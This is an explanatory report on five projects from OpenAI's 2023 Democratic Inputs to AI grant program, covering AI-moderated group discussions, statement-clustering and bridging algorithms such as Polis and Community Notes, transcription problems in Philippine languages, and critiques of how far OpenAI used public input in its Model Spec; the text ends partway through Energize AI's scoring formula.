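# Five projects from OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program: Inclusive.AI, Deliberation at Scale, Recursive Public, Rappler and Energize AI

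## What OpenAI asked for and what it did with the results

Democratic Inputs to AI was a grant program that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ran in 2023. OpenAI's nonprofit gave ten teams $100,000 each to build and test ways for the public to decide how AI systems should behave. The program mainly concerned large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and can converse, summarize and sort written opinions. Companies steer these models partly with written guidelines on matters like when to refuse a request or how to treat a political dispute. Company staff usually write these guidelines, and the ten teams tested ways for ordinary people to write some of them. Five of the projects, Deliberation at Scale, Rappler's aiDialogue, Recursive Public, Energize AI's Aligned and Inclusive.AI, together cover the main stages of a democratic process, from conversation to finding agreement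 to voting.

### The May 2023 call

OpenAI set the terms in *Democratic inputs to AI*, a call for applications dated May 25, 2023. Each team had to try its prototype on at least 500 people and publish a report by October 20. OpenAI planned to notify the winners by July 14, which left them about fourteen weeks to recruit participants, run the process and write it up. The teams also had to release their code under an open-source license.

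OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which "a broadly representative group of people" exchange opinions, deliberate, and then decide on an outcome through a transparent method. Deliberation is discussion in which people hear one another's reasons and may revise their views before deciding. OpenAI considered deliberation successful if participants moved closer to consensus, or even if they only understood better why they disagreed. It let the teams choose how to reach a decision, and mentioned majority voting, elected representatives and randomly chosen juries as options.

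OpenAI limited the questions to how models behave, explaining that engineers can change a model to follow a recommendation and compare it with the unchanged version. The grant did not cover the economic effects of AI or the distribution of its benefits, though OpenAI said a democratic process could address them too. The sample questions included under what conditions an assistant should give medical, financial or legal advice, how far it should adapt to a user's tastes, and how varied the people in generated images should be when a user asks for "a CEO" or "a nurse" without giving more detail.

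OpenAI wrote that it did not intend the experiments to be binding, "at least for now", and that the specific answers mattered less than progress in the process. It also wanted processes that could run online with large numbers of people, and acknowledged that this might mean losing some of the benefits of meeting in person.

### The teams and OpenAI's lessons

Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied, according to OpenAI's review of the results, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose ten, aiming for a range of backgrounds and methods.

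Deliberation at Scale and Rappler both used LLMs to moderate group discussions by asking questions, following up and summarizing. Deliberation at Scale, run by the Dutch group Common Ground (now Dembrane), brought people together in small video calls. Rappler, a news organization in the Philippines, combined online focus groups moderated by AI with in-person groups moderated by a human.

Recursive Public and Energize AI worked on finding agreement among many people's statements. The Taiwanese civic-technology community vTaiwan and the London policy institute Chatham House ran Recursive Public. Participants submitted statements and voted on them through Polis, an open-source website, and the project used LLMs to group the statements by theme. Energize AI built Aligned, a platform that ranks proposed guidelines by their support across groups that usually disagree, a method called bridging.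 Inclusive.AI, led from the University of Illinois, compared several voting methods among people with disabilities in the United States and people from the Global South.

Many of the ten teams found that people's opinions changed, sometimes from one day to the next. OpenAI concluded that a process for gathering public input should go deep enough to reach values people do not easily change, and be repeated often enough to detect real changes in opinion. OpenAI gave no figures for this finding, so it is hard to tell real changes of mind from ordinary variation in survey answers.

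Some teams noticed that the people they recruited online tended to be optimistic about AI, and that this optimism was associated with greater support for how AI models behave in general. This is a serious problem for a program that had asked for online processes, because the sample leans toward approval before any discussion begins. Most teams also had great difficulty reaching people with little internet access or experience, and speech-recognition software worked poorly for several Philippine languages.

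Remesh, a company that runs large online dialogues, led another of the ten projects. In every session, a few people thought it was wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and a majority vote gave them a result they strongly opposed. The project still produced guidelines, including one on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, of Independents and of Republicans supported.

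At the end of its review, OpenAI promised that a new Collective Alignment team of researchers and engineers would build a system to collect public input on model behavior and encode it in the company's models. The team would also run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes.

### What the Collective Alignment team did

The clearest statement that OpenAI was using any of the prototypes came three months later, in a talk recorded in OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024). Teddy Lee, a product manager on the team, said the team was incorporating "a number of the grant prototypes" into the company's development and deployment processes, but did not say which ones. Lee then described a procedure that began with a topic such as mental health. Experts reviewed example queries and identified the considerations that mattered, members of the public proposed and voted on the values and outcomes they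 wanted, and the experts then drafted specific behaviors to match. This procedure closely resembles the work of the Case Law team at the University of Washington, which built collections of example queries with expert help. Kevin Feng, a member of that team, spoke at the same event.

Outside observers Moats and Ganguly similarly reported in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* that OpenAI had involved members of two teams not among these five, Case Law and Remesh, "and possibly others".

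OpenAI next reported gathering public input on the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), the company said it had run pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. It said early findings had led directly to some changes in the text, but acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

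OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller exercise that followed in August. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between five and twenty prompts. OpenAI had written the prompts to raise questions on which reasonable people differ. For each prompt, participants ranked four possible responses, explained their ranking, scored some ready-made criteria for a good answer and wrote their own. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and compared its rankings with the participants'.

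They agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Part of the agreement may come from the ranking model rather than the Spec, because the model had been trained on human preference data. OpenAI acknowledged that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec.

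The company tried two ways of turning disagreements into amendments. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns and drafted changes to the Spec, then tested whether they improved agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher caught things the model missed, such as people's wish for an assistant to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, but one person could not read the answers of a much larger group. Staff then reviewed the proposals. They adopted some for the next release of the Spec, deferred others, and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. They did not take the final wording back to the participants.

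By OpenAI's own 2023 definition, the 2025 exercise was a survey, not a democratic process. Participants had no discussion with one another, and OpenAI made the decision. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) confirms that participants did not see the criteria others had written. The exercise left out what the five projects had worked on: group conversation, people responding to each other's statements, and a collective vote. OpenAI listed the need for "more time for deliberation" among the exercise's limitations.

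In January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues added a public dataset drawn from the same participants, with 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria for judging the responses. When a prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, for example, participants wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. The researchers then asked 982 people, most of them from the original group, to rank new responses. In individual comparisons, these people preferred the response that better met the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers recommend the dataset mainly for diagnosis and research, and warn against treating its scores as a general measure of quality.

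OpenAI does not credit any of the five projects with any part of its later work in these accounts, and there is no evidence in them that it used any of the five prototypes to shape a model. Lee mentions prototypes without naming them, so it remains possible that OpenAI did use some of the five. The projects may also have influenced the team's thinking in ways nobody wrote down.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, describes the current internal process, in which any employee can propose a change and staff from across the company's departments approve the final text. OpenAI listed "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs" among the sources of past changes and said it was still investing in collective alignment. A month later, chief executive Sam Altman made a broader commitment in OpenAI's *Our principles*, writing that key decisions about AI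 should come from democratic processes and not from AI labs alone. The news site The Decoder, in *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, found it unclear how that would work in practice while AI labs put millions into political lobbying. In October, Austin (2026) argued in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials still make the important choices without any political accountability.

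### The critique by Moats and Ganguly

Moats and Ganguly's assessment of the program is still the most thorough by outsiders. They read the call and all ten reports and questioned members of six teams, some only by email. Of the five projects covered here, they reached members of only Common Ground and Recursive Public. They praised the teams' ingenuity but thought the designs were remarkably similar, nearly all of them variations on Polis, and attributed this to the call. OpenAI had required at least 500 participants and had sketched a hypothetical system in which people vote on statements while a chatbot helps them clarify their positions.

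They saw six assumptions behind the call and most of the projects: that participation must scale, that it concerns a single general-purpose model, that one form of participation will do for everyone, that it should produce abstract principles, that people should agree on those principles, and that the participants should represent the wider public. They argue that principles are of limited help when two of them conflict, or when nobody can say whether a given response upholds them. Carl Miller, who worked on Recursive Public, told them that values are a good starting point for discussion but unsatisfying material for policy. In a representative sample, a group that is small in the population stays small, so larger blocs can outvote it.

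Not every team shared all six. Inclusive.AI sought out people whom a representative sample might overlook, and the organizers of Recursive Public worried that a push for consensus would hide differences of opinion. Moats and Ganguly cite both as signs that the program could have gone differently. They also tried a small alternative, an informal focus group of teachers in Kolkata who used ChatGPT to write quiz questions. The researchers expected complaints about Western examples, but one teacher worried that if schools across the country used the same model, students would learn to predict the questions. A single conversation proves little about method, but a request for general principles seems unlikely to have brought up that worry.

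Marci Harris of the civic-technology organization PopVox, whom Moats and Ganguly cite, objected more bluntly that a non-binding process is not democratic and that an exercise with nothing at stake is merely "market research". Moats and Ganguly add that calling a project a "pilot" tends to postpone the harder discussion of what the eventual procedure would look like and who owns the data and the models.

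OpenAI had anticipated part of this. In the call, the company presented the grants as a first, non-binding experiment and described its efforts as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it. It also told applicants to guard against participation washing, the use of consultation for show. And there are good reasons not to bind a company to a procedure that nobody has tested. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale of six levels for the power an organization hands over. At level 0 it decides alone. At level 1 it chooses the question, hears the public's answer and interprets it as it likes. At level 2 the public's decision takes effect unless the organization vetoes or amends it by rules fixed beforehand, and from level 3 upward there is no veto. They warn against climbing the scale with a process that leaves its participants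 uninformed or that outsiders can manipulate, because the organization may end up bound to a bad decision. (Aviv Ovadya advised the grant program, and Flynn Devine, another of the authors, worked on Recursive Public.)

By these definitions, the 2025 exercise belongs at level 1, and the 2023 pilots barely reach it because they fed into no particular decision. In 2023 it was fair to defend the work as only a beginning. That defense is weaker now, because OpenAI has had three years to test something more binding and its staff still approve every change to the Spec.

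Most of the team members who spoke to Moats and Ganguly had enjoyed the program, and by all accounts OpenAI did not interfere with the projects after funding them. Many also thought the company was not very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan. These impressions come from a handful of people, none of them from Rappler, Energize AI or Inclusive.AI. A lack of interest in participants' answers would be consistent with the call, in which OpenAI had put the methods first, but it would not explain why the company's later accounts of public input also leave out the five teams' methods.

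## Group discussions run by an AI moderator: Deliberation at Scale and Rappler

In 2023, Deliberation at Scale and Rappler both built their projects around group discussions, whereas participants in OpenAI's 2025 exercise judged AI responses individually. Group discussions usually need a moderator to ask questions and draw out quieter members, and hiring hundreds of trained moderators is expensive. Both teams gave all or part of this job to an AI. Their experience and some later research suggest that AI is more useful for summarizing a discussion than for leading one.

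### Deliberation at Scale

The Dutch-led team behind Deliberation at Scale argued that people respond differently to a proposal when they discuss it in a small group than when they vote on it in private. Moats and Ganguly consider this attention to the social side of deliberation the team's main innovation. Jorim Theuns, who presented the project at OpenAI's demonstration day in September 2023, said the team wanted very large-scale deliberation that was still open-ended and conversational.

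Participants signed in on a website, and the software randomly assigned them to video calls of three or four people. An AI moderator led each call, and the group tried to agree on principles for AI. Participants wrote most of the statements themselves and gave their opinions on them.

The third and last test had 449 participants. Innovation Origins' *What did OpenAI think of it?* quotes a post by team member CeesJan Mol that gives the totals. People expressed 6,835 opinions on 602 statements, and Mol thought the team could confidently say that people agreed on 226 of the statements (38%).

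That is about eleven opinions per statement, more than one group of three or four could supply if each person answered once. Either the groups also judged statements from other groups, or many of the opinions were about a few statements that the team had shown to everyone. The agreement would be more impressive if groups judged each other's statements, since four people can easily agree on a sentence they have just written together. Mol did not explain how much support a statement needed to count as agreed. The number of agreed statements also can't show what the conversation contributed, which would require a comparison with similar people who voted on the same statements without talking.

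Mol also passed on complaints that some people left partway through, which is a serious loss in a group of three. One participant could not tell whether the others had seen their answers, because nobody responded. A good human moderator would probably have noticed and brought that person in. Team members admitted to Moats and Ganguly that the AI moderators could be clunky, but thought this hardly mattered to participants, most of whom seemed to enjoy the sessions and said they had learned from them. Their enjoyment is weak evidence that the moderator worked well, though, because they may have liked meeting one another.

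According to OpenAI, taking part also made people more likely to think that the public could help guide AI behavior. The Remesh project had the same result. OpenAI did not say how large the change was, and people who have just spent an evening on a question may be inclined to view the exercise favorably.

This team and Recursive Public also took their work to officials and other interested parties through a collaboration with a municipal government and a series of roundtables. They found clear interest in using AI to improve democratic processes, but also caution about how much power democratic institutions should give to AI systems and their developers.

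The Dutch team was also cautious about the public's power. Its members told Moats and Ganguly that nobody can expect ordinary people to be well informed about both AI and the workings of government, so the sessions might serve best as the start of a conversation with local government. In their report, they wrote that different situations might need different tools, and quoted a commentator who suggested that fitting a particular society and culture "might be a strength". This conclusion is surprising for a project called Deliberation at Scale, but it fits with what Rappler was finding in the Philippines.

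### Rappler's aiDialogue

Rappler believed that no single form of consultation would be enough for a technology with effects as wide as AI's. Its journalists had reported on social media platforms for years, and it blamed the platform companies for failing to invest in staff and technology that could handle local concerns. It wanted people in the Global South to have a say in the rules for AI before something similar happened.

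The team therefore offered people more than one way to take part. In aiDialogue, an online chat room, they typed their answers to an AI moderator called Rai. In the other focus groups, they spoke to a human moderator, either online or in person. Rappler hoped this choice would bring in people with little access to technology, and wanted to see whether participants expressed their views differently in writing than in speech.

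Rai was ChatGPT prompted to act as a focus group moderator. It collected participants' answers to a question such as how AI should be governed, summarized them, and asked follow-up questions. It then drafted policy ideas from the answers. An online session took about an hour and a half.

Rappler kept its groups small and private, and put people with shared demographic traits together. Small groups let anyone checking the results trace a policy idea back to what particular participants had said, which Rappler thought would build confidence in the process. People may speak more freely among their peers, but they are less likely to hear the reasons of someone whose life is very different from theirs. Deliberation at Scale matched participants at random, which made such exchanges more likely.

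Rappler's chief executive, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, announced aiDialogue on September 16, 2023, at a summit in Taguig, Metro Manila (Rappler, 2023). The team then tested the process in Iloilo, in the central Philippines, and Rappler invited readers to sign up for two online sessions on October 17. By October 19, the day before OpenAI's deadline for reports, the team had held 15 consultations, four of which combined human and AI moderators. It continued holding them until November, with participants from across the country and from various sectors. To reach OpenAI's minimum of 500 people through the first 15 sessions alone, Rappler would have needed more than 30 people in each, a large number for a focus group.

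Those 15 sessions produced 95 policy ideas. Rappler took this as evidence that an LLM can process both typed and spoken contributions from many kinds of people. But the models were poor at producing enforceable rules, and Rappler concluded that human experts had to add the detail. For instance, transparency was among participants' main concerns, and an enforceable rule on it would have to specify what an AI company must disclose, to whom, and what happens if it does not.

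Participants recognized that the AI-moderated sessions could reach more people, but more of them found the human-moderated sessions engaging, meaningful and trustworthy, and felt heard in them. This is the most direct comparison of human and AI moderators from either project, but Rappler described it as initial feedback, and only four of the consultations combined the two kinds of moderator. Participants also typed in the AI-moderated chat room but spoke in the human-moderated sessions, so some may have preferred the human-moderated sessions because they liked talking more than typing.

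### Transcription errors and manipulation

The human-moderated groups also depended on AI. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system, transcribed the recordings, and an LLM then summarized what people had said. Whisper often made mistakes in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, three major Philippine languages, and Rappler found that some of these errors significantly changed the meaning of a participant's views.

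A small transcription error can change what a speaker appears to say. The American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Assessment of Whisper AI as a Tagalog Language Transcription Tool* (2023) gives the example of "hanggang ngayon", which means "until now". Whisper dropped a consonant and wrote "hanggang ayon", and "ayon" is a Tagalog word that expresses approval. In a public consultation, an error like that could make someone who was only talking about time appear to express approval. Whisper also sometimes repeated the same line of text for minutes of a recording. Cortico (2023), which works with recorded community conversations, found that Whisper occasionally inserted plausible phrases that nobody had spoken.

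An LLM that summarizes such a transcript can't easily detect the wrong words and may turn them into a sensible policy idea. Only someone who knew the language and went back to the recording would notice. The errors also affected the people Rappler had most wanted to include. It had offered spoken sessions partly for those who were less comfortable with technology, and these sessions relied on Whisper, while typed contributions in the chat room did not. A team that wants to hear from speakers of these languages therefore has to budget for people to check the transcripts, which reduces the savings from using AI.

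In 2025, after the project had ended, Chua, Burce and colleagues at De La Salle University wrote that accurate speech recognition still had limited availability in the Philippines, especially for local languages.

Rappler also warned that disinformation networks and online mobs had already manipulated public opinion through social media, so even a survey might only measure the results of that manipulation. This concern applies to online consultation in general. A campaign can corrupt a consultation by flooding it with false participants, and small private groups offer some protection against this if the organizers know who is in them. Rappler's deeper worry was that real participants may arrive with opinions that a campaign has already shaped, which identity checks can't fix. Discussion might help if the moderator is willing to press people on where they heard a claim and why they believe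 it.

### What an AI moderator loses and gains

Moats and Ganguly report that one of the ten teams, which they don't name, found LLMs less effective than human moderators because the LLMs were too deferential to ask tough follow-up questions. A moderator who politely summarizes a person's first answer and moves on will collect many stock phrases, because people often start with them on a subject like AI.

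Moats and Ganguly also doubt that an LLM working from a transcript could interpret silence and laughter. In their focus group of teachers in Kolkata, ChatGPT replaced an English example sentence about a fox with one about Durga Puja, a local festival. The teachers paused for a long time and chuckled. The researchers could not tell whether the teachers found the new sentence charming or were laughing at its clumsiness. A human moderator can at least notice the laughter and ask about it, as theirs did.

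In a chat room like Rai's, participants can't hear one another pause or laugh, and the moderator's questions shape most of their experience. People on a video call can see and answer one another even if the AI moderator picks up only their words. This may be why a clunky moderator did so little harm in Deliberation at Scale, while Rappler's participants preferred a human. If so, a designer who has to use a weak AI moderator should put people in a video call and let them lead most of the discussion themselves.

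An AI moderator makes it easier to run many small discussions at once. In groups of three or four, the 449 people in the Dutch team's final test would fill roughly 110 to 150 calls. If all the calls took place at the same time without AI, each would need its own human moderator. Others have since used AI-assisted moderation with more people. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes Meta's second community forum on AI chatbots, in which 1,545 people in four countries met in video groups of ten on a Stanford platform that moderated the discussions.

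Later research is more favorable to AI than Rappler's feedback was, but most of it concerns a task other than moderating discussion. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained an AI mediator to read people's written opinions on a social or political issue and draft a statement of what the group had in common. The participants criticized the draft, and the mediator revised it. Across 5,734 participants, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. They also often changed their views afterward, moving closer together. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025) noted in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the system wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took minutes.

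These results are compatible with Rappler's. LLMs are good at writing fair summaries of several opinions, but Rappler's participants were judging who made them feel heard. Relying on people's approval of a summary is also risky, because the statement that is easiest to approve may leave out the hardest disagreement.

The AI system in *Beyond Moderation*, an experiment from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, worked more like a moderator. People held several rounds of online discussion. Between rounds, the system wrote statements that might win general agreement, participants voted on them, and the system suggested what to focus on next. Participants preferred these conversations, which were also more nuanced, and the effects were strongest among people who had started with the most extreme views. The system helped steer the discussion, but between rounds, when it could draw on everything people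 had already written and voted on.

Rappler and the Dutch team used 2023 models. Current models would probably ask sharper questions, and those that process audio might detect long pauses. Some of the deference may also have come from the prompts, which a team can quickly rewrite. A new comparison should have human and AI moderators lead sessions in the same format, either spoken or typed, so that participants judge only the moderator.

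### What the teams did with their tools

After the final test, OpenAI sent the Dutch team an email full of praise and asked how it wanted to continue the collaboration. Dembrane, the company that Theuns founded with Evelien Nieuwenburg, went on to apply the work to subjects other than AI and changed the technology's role. By October 2024 it offered a tool that records, transcribes and analyzes conversations, according to IO+'s *A sneak preview of the AI Pitch Competition* (2024). Bram Delisse of Dembrane told IO+ that the company tried to use as little AI as possible and that the analysis relied only on quotes from participants: "it's not the AI talking; it's the community talking". This description is a little too generous, because software that chooses which quotes to show still strongly influences what a reader takes away.

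To protect privacy, the tool did not record who said what. This made the results less traceable than Rappler had wanted, since a reader could not easily tell whether one talkative person or ten different people had raised a point. Delisse also worried that people in power might use the tool to learn about a community and then do nothing with its ideas. One remedy under consideration was to show every participant the full results automatically.

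Dembrane joined AI4Deliberation, a €3 million European research consortium of 13 organizations that builds open-source tools for public participation, in December 2024, according to IO+'s *Empowering every voice* (2024). A Ukrainian group tried Dembrane's tool in its Deliberative Democracy Lab in 2026, with a person moderating and the AI system keeping the record. The organizers wrote in KSE Bridge's *An AI assistant for group discussions* (2026) that the tool had spared the group and the moderator from taking notes, and that its results became more nuanced the more often people went back to it during the discussion.

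Rappler kept its AI moderator. Don Kevin Hapal, its head of data and innovation, said in DW Akademie's *Advancing dialogue with the help of AI* that local governments had used aiDialogue to consult constituents and then drawn up local policies. He did not name the governments or the policies. Rappler also sold AI-powered market research, which had become profitable. It reused the name Rai for a chatbot that uses its news coverage to answer questions, and describes this chatbot as vastly different from the 2023 moderator. Hapal said the team had many conversations with OpenAI during the project, but "nothing concrete" came of them in the end.

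## Sorting statements to find agreement: Recursive Public and Energize AI

When hundreds of people write down their views on AI, someone has to choose which statements represent the group. Recursive Public and Energize AI left much of this choice to software that looks for agreement among people who usually disagree. Both teams reported high agreement, but much of it came from one team asking general questions and the other discarding less popular proposals.

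### How Polis finds agreement

Recursive Public used Polis, where the organizers post a question and a few opening statements. Participants vote agree, disagree or pass on each statement they see, and can add statements of their own for others to vote on. They can't reply to one another, so someone who dislikes a statement can only vote against it or write a better one. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) calls this a "wiki-survey" because people write the survey while they answer it.

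Polis then compares everyone's votes and places people who voted alike close together on a map. A standard clustering method, k-means, divides them into groups, usually two or three. The software uses only people's votes, not their party, age or nationality.

To find statements that bridge the groups, Polis works out what share of each group agreed and multiplies the shares together (with a small correction when there are few votes). Suppose 80 people fall into group 1 and 20 into group 2:

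| | Group 1 (80 people) | Group 2 (20 people) | Overall support | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% | 40% | 80% | 0.36 |
| Statement B | 70% | 65% | 69% | 0.455 |

A wins by majority count even though most of the smaller group doesn't support it, while B wins when multiplying. Multiplying also gives members of the smaller group more influence. One more supporter there would raise B's score by 0.035, compared with about 0.008 in the larger group.

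The drawback is that a statement most people support can be left out. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a Polis process that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, ran with a representative sample of 1,002 Americans. According to Democracy Technologies, 58% supported and 27% opposed a proposal that an AI should actively correct historical injustices and systemic biases in its decisions, and the organizers left it out for lack of consensus. Leaving a proposal out favors the company's existing practice, which then continues by default.

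### Recursive Public sets an agenda

Recursive Public adapted the method of vTaiwan, a volunteer community that has spent years bringing the public into Taiwanese lawmaking. vTaiwan cares more about involving every interested party than about having a representative sample. When it discussed the rules for Uber, for example, it made sure Uber drivers, taxi drivers, passengers and policymakers all took part. vTaiwan's partners on Recursive Public were Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organization based in the US and UK.

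"Recursive" refers to results passing back and forth between the public and decision-makers. Devine and colleagues wanted each result to feed into the next discussion, possibly among different people, with decision-makers reporting back throughout. Most consultations ask one group about one issue, once, and send the result to a government. The team argued that AI changes too fast for a single consultation to stay useful. In their original proposal, vTaiwan and Chatham House planned to take the findings to leaders at Britain's 2023 AI summit.

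The team recruited 528 people internationally, another 327 through a Chatham House youth network and another 212 in Taiwan, for a total of 1,067. However, it also gave the number of participants in the online consultations as "700+". The international group came from 52 countries, but 52% lived in the UK, 52% worked in or around AI, and about 65% were men. The team found them through social media, professional contacts and newsletters, including that of Effective Altruism London.

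The first consultation asked what should be top of the agenda as humanity develops and uses AI (mySociety, 2024). Participants voted on 389 statements. At least 70% agreed on 307 of them (79%), and at least 90% agreed on 171 (44%). Participants wanted more transparency about how organizations use AI, more public education, and attention to AI's energy use. They voted 83 to 4 in favor of including civil society, academia, industry and open-source developers in global regulation. They rejected a world government or a single global agency for AI but liked the idea of a permanent international forum.

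These percentages count all voters together, without multiplying across groups. By the 70% standard, Statement A in the example above would count as firm consensus and Statement B would fall just short. OpenAI said Recursive Public's process was designed to find proposals with strong support across polarized groups, but these percentages don't measure that. Each statement also reached only some of the 528 participants. Even the examples of strong agreement that the team chose to publish had fewer than 90 votes for or against.

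### What the LLM clustering added

Polis didn't work well for such an open question, because people's votes didn't divide them into clearly distinct groups. So the team used Talk to the City, a tool from the AI Objectives Institute that sorts statements by meaning. An LLM first extracts the main arguments from what people wrote. The tool then converts each argument into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that arguments with similar meanings have similar numbers. It groups arguments with similar embeddings, and an LLM writes a label and a summary for each group.

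Polis groups people, while Talk to the City groups ideas. Grouping ideas is often more useful for setting an agenda, since people with different politics may share many priorities. The tool produced nine themes, which an analyst interpreted. A policymaker could learn far more from these themes than from 389 separate statements. Participants mostly agreed on digital rights, the power of AI companies and governments, and the environmental costs of AI. They were more divided on geopolitics, international governance, and a theme that mixed democracy with security.

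The team still had to use a good deal of judgment to interpret the map. The tool labeled one theme "AI and Environmental Sustainability" and another "AI in Environmental Sustainability and Conservation", and the team had to study the wording to work out that one was about the energy and materials AI consumes and the other about using AI to protect nature. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts could reasonably have interpreted the themes differently.

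Before making the map, the team removed statements with five or fewer votes and those on which fewer than 75% of voters gave the same answer, leaving 250 of the 389. Devine and colleagues hoped that grouping ideas would stop minority opinions from being obscured, but this filter works against that. If a fifth of participants strongly oppose a statement that everyone else supports, it stays on the map as an agreed priority, and its position doesn't show whether the same people object to several nearby statements. Polis groups people instead, which is meant to reveal this pattern.

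Vehbi Deger Turan of the AI Objectives Institute said in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute* that summarization was central to collecting public input longer than a tweet. Polis statements are short, which makes them easy to vote on but leaves little room for reasons or conditions.

### From general priorities to a difficult question

The team next asked what principles should guide AI on subjects that involve both human rights and local culture or law, such as women's rights and LGBTQ rights, and whether its answers should depend on the user's location. Agreement fell sharply in the youth group, where only 2 of 51 statements had at least 70% agreement and none reached 90%. Devine and colleagues concluded that the public may agree about AI governance in general but divide over narrower decisions.

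This is plausible, but the results from Taiwan complicate it. Participants there considered the same question and reached at least 70% agreement on 43 of 75 statements (57%). The youth group was international, while the Taiwanese participants shared a country and a legal system, which probably made it easier to agree on how AI should treat local differences. To measure the effect of a narrower question alone, the team would have had to ask the same people both the general and the specific question.

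The young participants also agreed more than the count of two suggests. Among those who took a side, 79% rejected the idea that ChatGPT should give different answers on women's rights depending on the country, and 72% rejected following a country's laws even if the country doesn't respect human rights. But 58% thought AI tools should reflect religious traditions in very religious countries. The team's analysts described the group as about evenly split between universal principles and local adaptation. The votes suggest that many people would let an AI adapt to local traditions but not at the expense of basic rights, a more useful distinction because a company could write a guideline from it.

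The team also had Claude, Anthropic's LLM, summarize the youth group's results. Claude sorted the 54 statements with at least ten votes into three themes by whether they favored universal principles, local adaptation or careful regulation, and gave the total votes for and against each theme. These totals can't be right. Claude counted 104 disagreements across the 17 statements on local adaptation, yet 207 people had disagreed with just one of them, the statement about women's rights. The totals can't be averages either, because the votes for and against universal principles add up to 367, more than the number of participants.

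Devine and colleagues reported "strong alignment" between Claude's summary and the one their analysts wrote, and printed the totals twice. The themes are sensible, which makes the faulty numbers easy to miss. Current models are much better at this kind of task, but there is little reason to use an LLM to add up votes when ordinary software can do it exactly.

In Taiwan, about 40 people also met in person to discuss the results of the online consultation. Most agreed that AI companies should not decide whether an answer is biased, but they argued about who should. They agreed that users should be able to switch between versions of an answer, but not on whether a model should adapt its answers to the local context. Most thought data rules needed updating, but they disagreed about where the limits should be.

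### Why consensus was not the end point

The team therefore treated disagreement as a result worth reporting. A company or government can use divisive statements to see where its decisions are likely to be controversial and need more discussion. The team was also wary of pushing for consensus. At the Taiwan meeting, for example, a list of only the agreed points would have looked like a success but left out most of what a company needed to know.

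Devine and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses in the pilot. vTaiwan's consultations traditionally lead to a decision by Taiwan's parliament, but nobody had promised to act on this one. The project was also too short to properly test its most distinctive idea, that one discussion could feed into the next. For a follow-up, the team proposed giving participants limited power over one concrete decision by an AI company. That would have been a better test than another broad agenda, because participants would have had to settle the details and the company would have had to respond.

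In Taiwan, the method has had a more direct connection to government. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* describes a pilot with the Ministry of Digital Affairs that adapted the vTaiwan process to generative AI. The pilot's topics included copyright, compensation, bias and public services, and one aim was to inform government policy.

### Energize AI's Aligned

Energize AI, a startup founded by the Harvard student Ethan Shaotran, wanted to turn public proposals directly into a constitution, a set of written rules for an AI model. In *Aligned*, Shaotran, Pesok and colleagues (2023) complained that the big AI labs often gathered public input through closed processes. They offered a public platform that any lab could use.

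*Democratic Input to AI Demo Day* (2023), an attendee's notes from OpenAI's demonstration day, describes the process. A participant proposed a guideline, and an AI system revised it to avoid partisan language. Other participants rated it, and an algorithm chose the guidelines with support from different sides. Neutral wording may help people judge a proposal on its merits. It may also remove the part they disagree about, so that they approve something milder than its author intended.

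Aligned borrowed its algorithm from Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets users add context to misleading posts. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, presents Community Notes as a model for AI alignment because it lets citizens decide instead of corporations.

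Unlike Polis, Community Notes doesn't sort people into separate groups. It places each person and each note on a scale of viewpoints, which it works out from the ratings. The code that Energize AI (2023) released does the same for guidelines, predicting each rating as follows:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + guideline's general appeal + (rater's viewpoint × guideline's slant)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and any other rating as 0. The software adjusts all these values to bring its predictions as close as possible to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. The slant accounts for support that comes mainly from one side, and the general appeal is the support that remains after allowing for viewpoints and for raters who like almost everything.

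For example, suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1, all have zero leniency, and the baseline is 0.3. A guideline with a general appeal of 0.2 and a slant of 0.5 has a predicted rating of 1 from the 80 raters and 0 from the other 20. A second guideline with a general appeal of 0.5 and no slant has a predicted rating of 0.8 from everyone. Overall support is 80% for both, but only the second passes because Energize AI required a general appeal above 0.375. Community Notes used a similar cutoff of 0.40.

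Energize AI then also required guidelines to be popular overall. Each guideline needed at least five ratings, and at least 80% of them had to be "helpful". This rule would exclude Statement B, which Polis preferred, because its overall support was 69%. Aligned therefore looked for proposals that were both very popular and acceptable to different sides. This standard is stricter than bridging alone and gives a large majority more power to block a compromise.

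Guidelines that passed received a final score:

score = (support − 0.1) + general appeal × (1.1 − support)

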